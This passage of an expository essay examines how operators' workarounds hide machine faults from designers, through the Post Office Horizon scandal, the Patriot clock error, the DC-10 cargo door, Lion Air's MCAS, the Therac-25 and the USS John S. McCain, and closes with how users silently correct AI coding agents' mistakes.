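In Britain, blame of this kind led to criminal convictions. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches around 1999. Most branches belong to sub-postmasters, who run them as small businesses. The Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls, when a branch had less cash than Horizon's records showed.

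Suppose a software fault makes Horizon overstate the cash a branch should hold by £2,000. The sub-postmaster counts the cash again, finds no mistake, and has to settle the account before starting a new accounting period. If the sub-postmaster puts in £2,000 of personal savings, the cash matches Horizon's figure and the only visible sign of the fault disappears. Someone at head office who compares this branch with one where the sub-postmaster refused to pay will see a loss only at the second branch.

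Many sub-postmasters paid the shortfalls. Others could not afford to, so they falsely declared that the cash was there in order to open the next morning. Like a payment, this made the branch appear to balance, but it also exposed them to prosecution for false accounting. Unlike the submarine captains, who stayed silent, many in both groups had telephoned the helpline first. But the accounts showed only the payments and false declarations, which were recorded as money, and not the complaints.

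For many years the Post Office answered complaints by asserting that Horizon was "robust", according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020). A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019) that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause false shortfalls. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix, lists them with the years in which they occurred.

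One fault in Horizon came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. When a screen failed to clear, a member of staff pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the same delivery of cash several times. Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 similar cases at 88 branches over five years. In nearly all of them, the sub-postmaster had reversed the duplicate or the Post Office had corrected the account. These corrections were right, but together they hid the fault from Fujitsu for five years.

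Fujitsu's engineers also made corrections. They could enter transactions in a branch's accounts remotely, sometimes without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and in the older version of Horizon an entry could look as though the branch had made it. Such a correction might help the branch, but a sub-postmaster trying to trace a shortfall could not rule out a change that nobody had mentioned. For years the Post Office denied that such changes were possible.

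Operators' workarounds cannot explain that denial, or what happened in 2010. A fault known as the receipts and payments mismatch had made discrepancies disappear from the screen at about 60 branches, so their books seemed to balance when they did not. Notes from a meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff show that they understood this and discussed how to contain the news. According to the notes, if the fault became widely known, branches might lose confidence in Horizon, and it might affect court cases in which sub-postmasters were disputing the system's data.

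The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce errors, while the Post Office maintained that the system's data were always accurate. Courts across the UK had convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. By mid-2025, more than 7,000 people had received over £1 billion in redress, and the inquiry expected about 10,000 to be eligible.

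Most of the responsibility for the prosecutions therefore lies with an organisation that had been told, and in part already knew, that its system made mistakes. The payments still made the fault look rarer to everyone else, including the courts and other sub-postmasters. Many who rang the helpline recalled being told that nobody else was having this trouble. People who believed that were more likely to suspect their staff or their own arithmetic, and to pay.

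## How a workable stopgap delays redesign

Even designers who, unlike the Post Office, have nothing to hide may leave a known fault alone if operators can keep the machine working. A repair takes money and engineers' time now, while the workaround is already in use and requires almost nothing from the designer. The same reasoning will apply next month, so designers can keep postponing the repair.

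Delaying a redesign is often the right choice when other faults have no safe workaround. But it is a mistake if the workaround has bigger drawbacks than the designer thinks, or works only in conditions that are about to change.

### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, asked why so few companies benefit from improvement methods that have clearly worked elsewhere. They studied the question for a decade, with more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. They concluded that many companies fall into a *capability trap*, in which people work so hard to maintain output that they have no time to deal with the problems that limit it.

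The trap starts when a process produces less than managers want. Output depends on the hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much it yields per hour. Managers can raise output at once by having people work longer. To improve the process, somebody has to find the cause of the trouble and test a remedy. That takes months for a simple machine and can take years for something as complex as product development, so managers under pressure tend to choose longer hours.

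Once people have given up their breaks and evenings, more hours for production can come only from time for maintenance, training and improvement. At first this does little harm, because a machine that goes without maintenance in March usually still runs in April. Repenning and Sterman call the delay before the harm appears a "grace period". Then breakdowns become more common, output falls, and managers ask for still more hours.

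Suppose a team works 50 hours a week. It spends 40 hours producing ten units an hour and the other ten on maintenance and improvement, so it makes 400 units. Managers want 440, so the team moves four hours to production and reaches the target in the first week. If the reduced upkeep then lowers hourly output by 2% a month, after five months the team makes about 398 units a week, slightly fewer than at the start. To get back to 440, it would have to spend nearly 49 hours on production, leaving little more than an hour a week for maintenance and improvement.

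The good early results can also mislead managers. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, managers press for the equivalent of six more productive hours per worker each week. Workers find two of those hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and quietly take the other four from training and improvement. Managers see a gain of six hours and conclude that people had been slacking, so when output later drops, they apply more pressure. Workers learn to hide their difficulties, as at one firm where the development engineers' motto was "never reveal you have a problem until you also have the solution".

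Repenning and Sterman's simulations show that these pressures are enough to produce the pattern, and managers and engineers described it to them in interviews. Repenning and Sterman report seeing it in almost every organisation they studied, but a dozen or so cases are not enough to show how common it is elsewhere. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference abstract, suggests that the same pattern contributed to the fatal collapse of a bridge in Minneapolis.

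People who work around a fault in a machine usually could not redesign it, so their extra effort takes no time from the engineers who could. A factory team, by contrast, divides its own hours between production and improvement, as nurses do in Tucker and Edmondson's model. The theory still applies to how engineers choose what to fix. They tend to work on whatever falls short of its target, and a good workaround keeps a faulty machine on target. (If there is no target, as with the F-35's ALIS software, there is no shortfall to notice.) The machine may not deteriorate while the repair is delayed, but its maker may sell more units, and operators may start using it in ways that the workaround does not cover.

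### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the air base there did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer calculated time.

When a Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. It then processes signals only from that area, called the *range gate*. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and tracks it.

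The computer's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert this whole number into seconds, and its 1970s design could hold only 24 binary digits. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form, so the result was too small by about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth counted. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the error had grown to about a third of a second. GAO calculated how far this would move the range gate away from a Scud:

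| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A third of a second matters because a Scud travels about 2,000 metres per second, judging by these distances. After about 20 hours, the gate would have shifted by 50%, too far for the system to track a Scud.

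Engineers had designed the Patriot for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles that flew at less than half a Scud's speed. Crews would stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection, and each time they shut the system down to move, its clock would restart from zero. After four hours, the gate would be off by only about 27 metres for a Scud, and by less than half that for the slower targets. These restarts would hide the clock error as well as a deliberate workaround would, even though the crews would not know there was an error to correct.

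In the Gulf, by contrast, batteries generally stayed in one place to defend bases and cities. Their crews could still have kept the error small by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Doing this every eight hours would have limited the shift to no more than 55 metres and taken less than five minutes a day.

Israeli commanders took the first measurements of the problem by attaching portable data recorders to the Patriots they controlled. On 11 February their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software. The data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

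American units had no recordings of their own. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and according to GAO, US commanders decided against portable ones because they believed a recorder could cause an unexpected shutdown. GAO does not report whether this had ever happened. It mentions interviews with officials in Huntsville and Washington but none with the commanders, so the explanation may be second-hand. The fear was reasonable, since a battery cannot protect anyone if it shuts down during an attack. But without recorders, the Army had to rely on crews' reports, other intelligence and an ally's data to learn about its own batteries.

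Army officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They still confirmed the error and released corrected software on 16 February, five days after receiving the data. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

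In the meantime, on 21 February, the project office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and told them that a software change was on its way. The office did not specify a number of hours. Officials said they had presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to miss its targets, so they saw no need for more detailed advice. The battery at Dhahran had been running for just over 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so it must have begun that run at about the time the message went out.

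The shift grows in proportion to time, so the missing number was easy to work out. A 20% shift after eight hours implies a 50% shift after 20. GAO found that officials had not used the Israeli data to make this calculation. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have needed no new software, and the office could have sent it as soon as it had confirmed the error. The battery would then have searched for the Scud in the right place, though we cannot know whether it would have hit it.

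Officials wrongly assumed that crews were restarting the system often enough to keep the error small. This did little to delay the software correction, which took the programmers less than a week. It had more effect while crews waited for the correction, because it led officials not to tell them how to limit the error. The assumption may also have made delivery seem less urgent, although transport is the only reason GAO reports for the delay.

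### The DC-10's cargo door

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 airliner had a rear cargo door that opened outwards, so air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against its latches. To close it, a ground worker used an electric motor to drive four latches around rollers on the door sill. The worker then pulled down a handle, which slid a lockpin behind each latch, closed a small vent door and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches had not closed fully, the handle was supposed to stick, which would leave the vent door open and prevent the cabin from pressurising normally.

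The motor sometimes failed to close the latches, so ground crews had to finish the job by hand. By June 1972, airlines had sent McDonnell Douglas more than a hundred reports of trouble closing the door, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Safety*. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, knew that a cargo hatch had blown off during certification tests in 1970, and that the agency had ordered a correction.

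On 30 May 1972, McDonnell Douglas issued a service bulletin recommending that airlines install thicker wiring to give the latch motor more power. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973) quotes the bulletin's stated reason, which was that three airlines had reported latch failures and that latching the doors by hand delayed flights. Because ground crews could get the door shut, the company could treat the fault as a punctuality problem. The change was optional, and American Airlines had not made it two weeks later.

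On 12 June, a ground worker in Detroit was closing the rear cargo door of American Airlines Flight 96. The handle would not go down with normal force, so he pushed it with his knee. It closed, but the vent door sat slightly crooked. He showed this to a mechanic, who approved the aircraft for departure. The warning light in the cockpit stayed off.

As the aircraft climbed through 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario, the cargo door blew out. The air in the passenger cabin then pushed part of the floor down into the cargo compartment, cutting or jamming many of the cables that ran through the floor to the tail. The crew managed to land at Detroit, and 11 of the 67 people on board had minor injuries.

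Factory tests showed how the door had seemed locked when it wasn't. A force of about 120 pounds on the handle bent the mechanism enough for the handle to close without the lockpins in place. The bent part could also press the switch that turned off the warning light. Pushing harder is a natural response to a stiff handle, but here it removed the main signs that the door was unsafe.

The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, recommended two changes on 6 July. The first would make it physically impossible for a worker to close the handle, even by force, unless the lockpins were engaged. The second would add vents between the cabin and the rear cargo compartment, so that losing the door would put less pressure on the floor. The FAA replied the next day that airlines were checking their doors every 100 hours and would make two of the manufacturer's modifications within 300 hours. The FAA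 was considering further changes to the door, but said that complete venting might not be feasible.

The FAA had also drafted an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to modify the aircraft. By its own later account, it did not issue the order because McDonnell Douglas proposed a modification campaign through service bulletins instead. One bulletin, dated 3 July, called for a support plate to stop people forcing the handle.

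A DC-10 built for Turkish Airlines left the production line three months after the bulletins, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*. Factory records listed the support plate as fitted, but it was missing. The lockpins and the warning light switch were also wrongly adjusted. On 3 March 1974, a ground worker in Paris closed the rear cargo door and noticed nothing unusual. Nobody looked through the small view port for checking the lockpins.

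The door came off at about 11,000 feet. The Windsor aircraft had a lounge with no seats above the rear cargo compartment, but this one had rows of passengers there, and the heavier load made the floor collapse more severe. The collapse cut the controls to the tail, and the aircraft crashed into a forest 77 seconds later. All 346 people on board died, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10 TC-JAV, Sunday 3 March 1974*.

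It is unclear whether anyone forced the handle this time. The FAA's account mentions a suspicion that someone did, but the French accident report found that the faulty adjustments allowed the door to close without unusual force, which agrees with what the worker said. If he was right, no workaround that day caused the crash. But the earlier workarounds had helped make a dangerous lock look like a nuisance.

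The French commission of inquiry concluded that the Windsor accident had already revealed these risks, but that "no efficacious corrective action had followed". It recommended binding directives whenever safety was seriously at risk, regardless of cost. The FAA doubts that a directive would have saved this aircraft, because its records already showed the work as done.

### What the designers already knew

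In both cases, the people who could change the machine had been told about the fault, so it is hard to argue that operators' workarounds hid it from them. The Patriot office had the Israeli data for two weeks. McDonnell Douglas had more than a hundred complaints and then the Windsor accident. In the month of the accident, an engineer at Convair, a subcontractor, predicted in a memo that DC-10 cargo doors would come open and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Design News reports that Convair's managers did not pass the warning on because they assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew.

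Cost, priority and authority can explain most of the delay. Three manufacturers were competing for a market that many thought too small for all three, and a public order to modify the DC-10 could have hurt its sales. The FAA could have issued such an order but chose not to. Congress later accused the agency of "a sluggishness that approaches an indifference to public safety", according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. As with the Mark 14 torpedo, better information would not necessarily have led to a faster repair.

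The priority of a repair depends partly on how urgent it looks. If ground crews had been unable to latch the DC-10's door by hand, each motor failure would have grounded an airliner, and airlines would probably have insisted on a prompt repair. The repair might have been only a stronger motor, which would have left the lock as easy to force as before. But a stronger motor would have closed the latches more reliably, and the NTSB attributed the unlatched door at Windsor to low voltage at the motor.

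The stopgaps also made the risk look managed. The FAA could answer the NTSB's recommendations with a schedule of inspections and modifications, and Army officials could send a vague warning because they believed crews were not running their systems for long. Both the FAA and the Army could acknowledge a fault and still believe there was time to deal with it.

The FAA's response to the Paris crash gives some idea of how much this belief mattered. Within four days, the agency required three modifications that had been available for 20 months. Factory tests had shown in 1972 how the door could fail, so engineers had not needed those months to find out. But the deaths also made further delay much harder to defend, so we cannot tell how much of the urgency came from losing faith in the stopgaps. The evidence from the Patriot is more direct. Officials said their assumption about crews was the reason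 they had not specified a time limit, though they were explaining a fatal omission after the event.

As a stopgap, the FAA's order after the Paris crash required a member of the flight crew to check every cargo door before each flight (NTSB, 1974). About two weeks later, the FAA also ordered a new locking system for the doors.

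## What happens when the compensation stops

The Patriot's clock error would have done little harm in Europe, where crews expected to restart the system every few hours. The same software became dangerous in the Gulf, where crews stayed in one place and restarted it less often. A hidden defect can appear whenever the person, habit or device that corrects for it changes, even if the machine stays the same. Because people rarely think of the correction as something the machine depends on, they may remove it without realising the risk.

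### Two crews and one aircraft

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali replaced a sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8. The sensor measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft took off for Jakarta that evening, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and it kept shaking although the aircraft was not stalling.

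The false reading also triggered MCAS, an automatic function that tilts the tail to push the nose down when the angle seems too steep. Boeing had added MCAS to the MAX without telling pilots. The faulty sensor was the function's only source of data, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigators.

The captain saw a warning that the two airspeed displays disagreed, compared both with a standby instrument and found that the left one was wrong. The first officer was now flying, but whenever the first officer stopped trimming the nose up, the aircraft trimmed it down again. The captain then moved two switches to "cut out", which disconnected the electric motor that adjusts the tail. The first officer trimmed by hand and flew the rest of the way without the autopilot, according to the preliminary accident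 report quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Indonesian aircraft missing off Jakarta*.

The crew also worked through three checklists. According to Australian Aviation's *Indonesia releases preliminary report on Lion Air crash* (2018), none included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. The crew therefore continued to Jakarta and landed safely.

The captain told the engineers there what had happened and made an entry in the maintenance log. The entry listed the disagreements in airspeed and altitude and a warning light for the system that makes the control column feel heavier at speed. It did not mention the shaking column, the nose-down trim or the cut-out switches.

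The engineers worked on the faults in the log. They flushed the units that measure air pressure for the airspeed and altitude displays, cleaned an electrical connector in the control-feel system, and tested both on the ground. Both passed, but MCAS does not operate on a parked aircraft, so these tests could not reveal the fault, just as the Navy's tests in a tank of still water could not reveal the torpedo's depth error.

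Earlier log entries may also have drawn the engineers' attention away from the sensor. Leeham News' *Indonesian authorities release preliminary Lion Air crash report* describes a series of them, nearly all about airspeed and altitude. Only one mentioned a stall-warning fault and an angle-of-attack reading that was out of range. Mechanics had responded by replacing the sensor, and the new one had passed its test, so anyone who read the log that night would have thought the sensor had already been dealt with.

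A different crew took off in the same aircraft at 6:20 the next morning, as Lion Air flight 610. Their briefing did not mention the previous evening's log entry or the repairs, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*. The control column shook and the nose kept dropping, as before. The captain raised it more than 20 times with the column's trim switch, but neither pilot used the cut-out switches. Then the captain handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

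The people compensating for the flaw changed twice. Overnight, a crew that did not know anyone had needed the cut-out switches took over from the crew that had found them. In the last minutes, the pilot who was managing to hold the nose up handed control to the other pilot, who could not.

### How much the log entry mattered

KNKT's final report lists the incomplete log entry as one of nine contributing factors. The investigators concluded that it made it harder for both the engineers and the next crew to respond correctly. Five of the nine factors concern MCAS's reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, a missing alert and the lack of guidance on MCAS. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the report treats Boeing as the catalyst for the whole series of events.

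Only about seven hours passed between the Lion Air 737 MAX's landing in Jakarta and its last take-off, so no log entry could have led Boeing to redesign MCAS in time. A complete entry could still have helped the mechanics and the next crew. The stall warning, which shakes the control column, uses the same sensor as MCAS, so a mechanic who read about the shaking would have had a reason to suspect that sensor again. The next captain might have used the cut-out switches if he had read about them in the log.

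But knowing about the switches might not have been enough. After the crash, Boeing reminded all 737 MAX crews to use them. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew used them when MCAS pushed the plane's nose down, but they then could not trim it by hand, and it crashed. All 157 people on board died.

Operators' compensation can be as fragile when designers plan for it as when they don't know about it. Boeing in effect made pilots part of the design by assuming in its safety assessment that a crew would recognise the unwanted trim and stop it quickly. Yet Euronews (2019) reports that nobody had told pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction of the system. The Lion Air crew from Bali did roughly what Boeing expected, but the next crew did not. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that, before regulators certify an aircraft, manufacturers use robust methods to check their assumptions about how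 pilots respond to failures.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

Pilots compensated for the flaw in the Lion Air case, but in an earlier case electrical circuits compensated for a machine's flaw without any of its users knowing that there was one.

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed 11 of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

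To make X-rays, the machine fired a beam with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment, because the equipment in its path absorbed most of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive the strong beam with nothing to weaken or spread it. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied mainly on software.

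The software had a fault that depended on how fast the operator typed. After the operator entered the treatment type, the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time the software did not detect corrections. If an operator typed "x" for X-rays, changed it to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds, the turntable moved to the position for electrons, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

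On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" out of habit, since most of her patients needed X-rays, and corrected it with the speed of practice. The machine stopped almost at once with the message "Malfunction 54", and its display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed "P" for "proceed". The first shot had been so strong that it saturated the machine's detectors, which caused the low reading. The patient was getting up to find help when the second shot hit him. His prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later.

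### Why she pressed "proceed"

Pressing "P" was a reasonable response to what the operator could see. The Therac-25 often stopped for minor reasons, and a radiation therapist at another clinic reported as many as 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which the clinic attributed to underdoses. Some error messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain. If the machine classed the problem as minor, the operator could press "P" to resume, up to five times, before having to reset everything.

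An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that "it was not out of the ordinary for something to stop the machine." She had also been taught in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. Each time operators pressed "P" and the treatment finished normally, they had a little more reason to think a stop was harmless. The habit of pressing "P" did compensate for the machine's many false or minor stops, but operators could not distinguish those from a stop that followed an overdose.

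The habit had already contributed to an earlier accident. In July 1985, the machine at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator tried four more times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. Canadian regulators told AECL to remove the option to proceed after a dose-rate malfunction, but AECL only reduced the number of retries from five to three, which still allowed the single retry that the operator in Tyler needed.

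Even so, the habit of pressing "P" was not the main cause. Three weeks after the first accident in Tyler, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient. The intercom, broken in March, was working again, and when she heard a loud noise over it, she ran into the room without pressing "P". The patient had received only one shot but still died.

After the first accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. AECL told the clinic that it knew of no other overdoses, although it knew about the one at Hamilton. After the second accident, the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the message at will. It appeared only when someone typed quickly, so the operator's skill, which usually helps to hide a machine's faults, had exposed this one. Hager needed practice to type fast enough, and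 an AECL engineer could not reproduce the message until Hager explained that speed mattered.

### The same fault on the older machine

When news of the fault reached the University of Chicago, physicist Frank Borger wondered whether the university's Therac-20 had it too. He had noticed that the machine's fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using it. This could happen three times a week and then not again for months. Borger found that certain ways of editing the treatment settings coincided with the blown fuses, and he traced them to the same software fault. AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25.

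On the Therac-20, the protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance. Failures rose and fell with the arrival of beginners, as they do on any machine whose experienced users have learned to avoid trouble. But the Chicago staff could not have reported a dangerous software fault, because they had seen only a blown fuse.

AECL therefore had a record of software that had injured nobody, but on a machine whose hardware interlocks prevented it from doing so. We do not know how much this record influenced the decision to drop the interlocks. Leveson and Turner suggest only that companies in general were starting to think hardware protection was not worth the expense, or to trust software too much. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared routines. But in its safety analysis of March 1983, the company did treat past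 use as reassurance. It assumed that extensive testing, including testing "under field conditions", had reduced programming errors, left any remaining errors out of the calculation, and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

The Therac-25 also had safety checks in its software, and one of them stopped working at regular intervals. While the machine prepared for a treatment, the software counted its passes through the set-up routine and checked the turntable's position whenever the count was not zero. The count could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. In January 1987, an operator in Yakima, Washington, pressed the "set" button just as the count returned to zero. The machine paused, he pressed "P" to proceed, and a patient who should have received 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

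If an operator is equally likely to press the button during any pass, this check fails once in 256 tries. A tester who tried it 100 times would have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it fail.

AECL's final repair plan, in July 1987, removed the single-key restart after any dose-related stop and added a circuit, independent of the software, that would shut off the beam after one abnormally strong pulse. The circuit restored the kind of protection that had kept the Therac-20's patients safe. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have, so one piece of software may now be hiding faults in another.

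### The captain's preferred mode

Operators on the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* coped with a complicated machine in a way that removed one of its safeguards. Early on 21 August 2017, the ship turned into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

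The ship had a touch-screen system for steering and speed. In its normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to act to transfer steering from one to the other. In backup manual mode, a sailor at one station could take the steering without any action at the other. This made sense on a warship, where sailors elsewhere might need to take over if an attack had destroyed the bridge.

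The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, usually ran the system in backup manual mode. He told investigators that this mode gave a "more direct form of communication" between the steering and the bridge controls, and that his crew was more comfortable with it. Captains of similar ships told him they sometimes preferred it too. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019), the written guidance treated the computer-assisted mode as normal, but the NTSB found that backup manual was common on the *McCain* and on other destroyers with the system.

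A ProPublica investigation by Miller, Rose and colleagues gives another reason: Sanchez had lost faith in the system after months of trouble. The system issued 63 alerts in August alone, mostly about the steering and mostly easy to clear. The second in command told investigators that the technicians usually responded by rebooting it. By this account, Sanchez ordered backup mode within a minute of another false alarm. But the NTSB noted that he did not give the earlier faults as a reason. Both accounts may be right, since people seldom list every reason for a habit. The evidence that he chose backup mode for comfort and simplicity is firmer, because it comes from what he told investigators.

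Shortly before the collision, Sanchez saw that the young helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, and ordered another sailor to take over the speed. During the change, someone mistakenly transferred steering to the second sailor's station. In the normal mode, the helmsman would have had to accept the transfer. When he turned the wheel and nothing happened, he reported a loss of steering. The screens showed which station had control, but only in small green text. A second mistake left the two propellers running at different speeds, which pulled the ship to the left. The collision came a little over three minutes after the helmsman's report.

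The steering worked throughout. The NTSB found that an emergency button on the bridge would have restored control to the helmsman and probably prevented the collision, according to PassageMaker. But many crew members thought the button sent control to the back of the ship.

### What the Navy had heard

The *McCain*'s crew had raised problems with the system. By March 2017, senior officers had designated it a major problem, and technicians were waiting to examine it in Singapore. Other technicians had visited in January but could not reproduce one of its crashes. Yet according to Miller and colleagues, no report in the Navy's database for problems with major ship systems mentioned this system until 2018, the year after the collision.

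The Navy had its own workarounds. In 2014, officials discovered that one component malfunctioned if it tracked more than 150 ships, so they told crews to delete some before the total got that high. Technicians sometimes disabled the touch screen so that an accidental tap would not move the rudder. The system ran for years without a major incident.

Newcomers had little experience or instruction to rely on. The helmsman had steered the ship alone only six times. The sailor who took over speed control and the one supervising them both came from a cruiser without the system, and the chief responsible for their training had received an hour of instruction at most. Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea* lists what the NTSB found missing from the written instructions, including how to move the steering from one bridge station to another. Sanchez had been on board when the system arrived and had become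 comfortable with backup mode during sea trials, an opportunity the sailors at the controls that morning had not had.

The NTSB named the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Backup manual mode was a contributing factor. The board also concluded that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the board's view that mechanical throttles give operators immediate feedback they can feel.

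After the collision, the Navy ordered every destroyer with the system to have one sailor steer and another control the speed, as Sanchez had attempted. It later required captains to certify that their crews could transfer the controls. The NTSB recommended using the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. In 2019 the Navy planned to fit physical throttles and simpler touch screens to new destroyers over the next seven years, and to 32 existing ones.

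### Who could have passed on a warning

In each case, people gave up some protection without knowing how much depended on it. Lion Air assigned a new crew, AECL left out circuits, and Sanchez chose a mode whose risks, according to Miller and colleagues, were not clear even to the Navy. But a better record would have helped in a different way each time.

The captain who flew from Bali knew about the cut-out switches and could have passed the workaround to the next crew with one more line in the log. Nobody in Chicago had such knowledge to pass on. The staff could have told AECL only that the fuses blew when classes started, and an engineer would still have had to work out why. That would have been slow, but AECL had years to do it before the first overdose.

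The *McCain* case falls somewhere in between. Sanchez could have told the Navy that he and other captains avoided the recommended mode, and that would have been a useful sign that something was wrong with it. But he could not have warned anyone about the missing safeguard if he did not understand it. Once the Navy knew how many ships were using backup mode, it might have found the danger by asking what that mode left out.

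### The flights that nobody investigates

We know about these defects in such detail because people died. Investigators write long reports when compensation fails and very few when it works, so accident reports are good evidence of how a failure can happen but cannot show how often operators succeed.

A fault that appears on ten flights and is corrected by the crew on nine leads to one crash, as does a fault that appears on 10,000 flights and is corrected on 9,999. The two accident reports could be almost identical, although the compensation rate is 90% in the first case and 99.99% in the second. Somebody who read only the reports could easily conclude that crews are bad at handling the fault, even if they correct it almost every time.

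The final Lion Air report covers a success as well as a failure, but investigators examined the successful flight from Bali closely only because the next one crashed. One success in two flights therefore does not mean that crews handle this fault half the time. If the second crew had also found the switches, the only result might have been another log entry about airspeed.

The same problem affects the causes investigators identify. The captain's log entry was incomplete, but so were those of the business jet crews who flew for years with a faulty airspeed indicator and did not record it. To estimate how much incomplete entries raise the risk of a crash, researchers would need to know how common such entries are on flights that land safely. The *McCain* collided in backup manual mode, but other destroyers used that mode without colliding. To compare the modes fairly, researchers would need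 the hours ships spent in each and the number of mistaken transfers in both, including those a sailor noticed and reversed.

Accident reports do not include every failure. The first Therac-25 patient known to have received an overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, said at once that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was not possible. The hospital could not explain the injury, and as far as Leveson and Turner could determine, nobody reported it to the US regulator until after the accidents in Tyler. A hospital in Yakima recorded another burn as "cause unknown", after considering whether the patient's heating pad had caused it. Staff recognised the burn as an overdose only a year later, when the same machine burned a second patient in a similar striped pattern.

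## How users of AI assistants and coding agents absorb failures

A ground worker who latched a DC-10's cargo door by hand left no trace of the extra effort unless somebody wrote it down. People who use an AI assistant often correct it by typing to it, so the conversation log may contain both the mistake and the correction. Researchers can therefore count some of these corrections, which nobody did for torpedoes or cargo doors. But users also deal with mistakes in other ways, most of which leave much less evidence.

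Suppose a programmer asks a *coding agent*, an AI program that can edit files and run commands, for a list of customers sorted by latest order. The agent sorts them by first order instead. The table shows what the programmer might do next, and what the AI company would see if it had only the conversation log.

| What the user does | What the log contains | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | Another prompt | An ordinary follow-up |
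| Corrects the agent in the chat | An objection, then new output | A mistake |
| Edits the code by hand | Nothing more | Code the user accepted |
| Deletes the code | Nothing more | Code the user accepted |
| Adds a standing instruction | Later sessions without the mistake | An agent that sorts correctly |
| Switches to another company's model | Nothing more (the rival's log shows a new request) | A finished task |
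| Gives up | Nothing more | A finished task |

Only the correction in the chat clearly shows that something went wrong. Even then, somebody has to read or classify the log before the correction can influence the next model.

### Objections to half of all prompts

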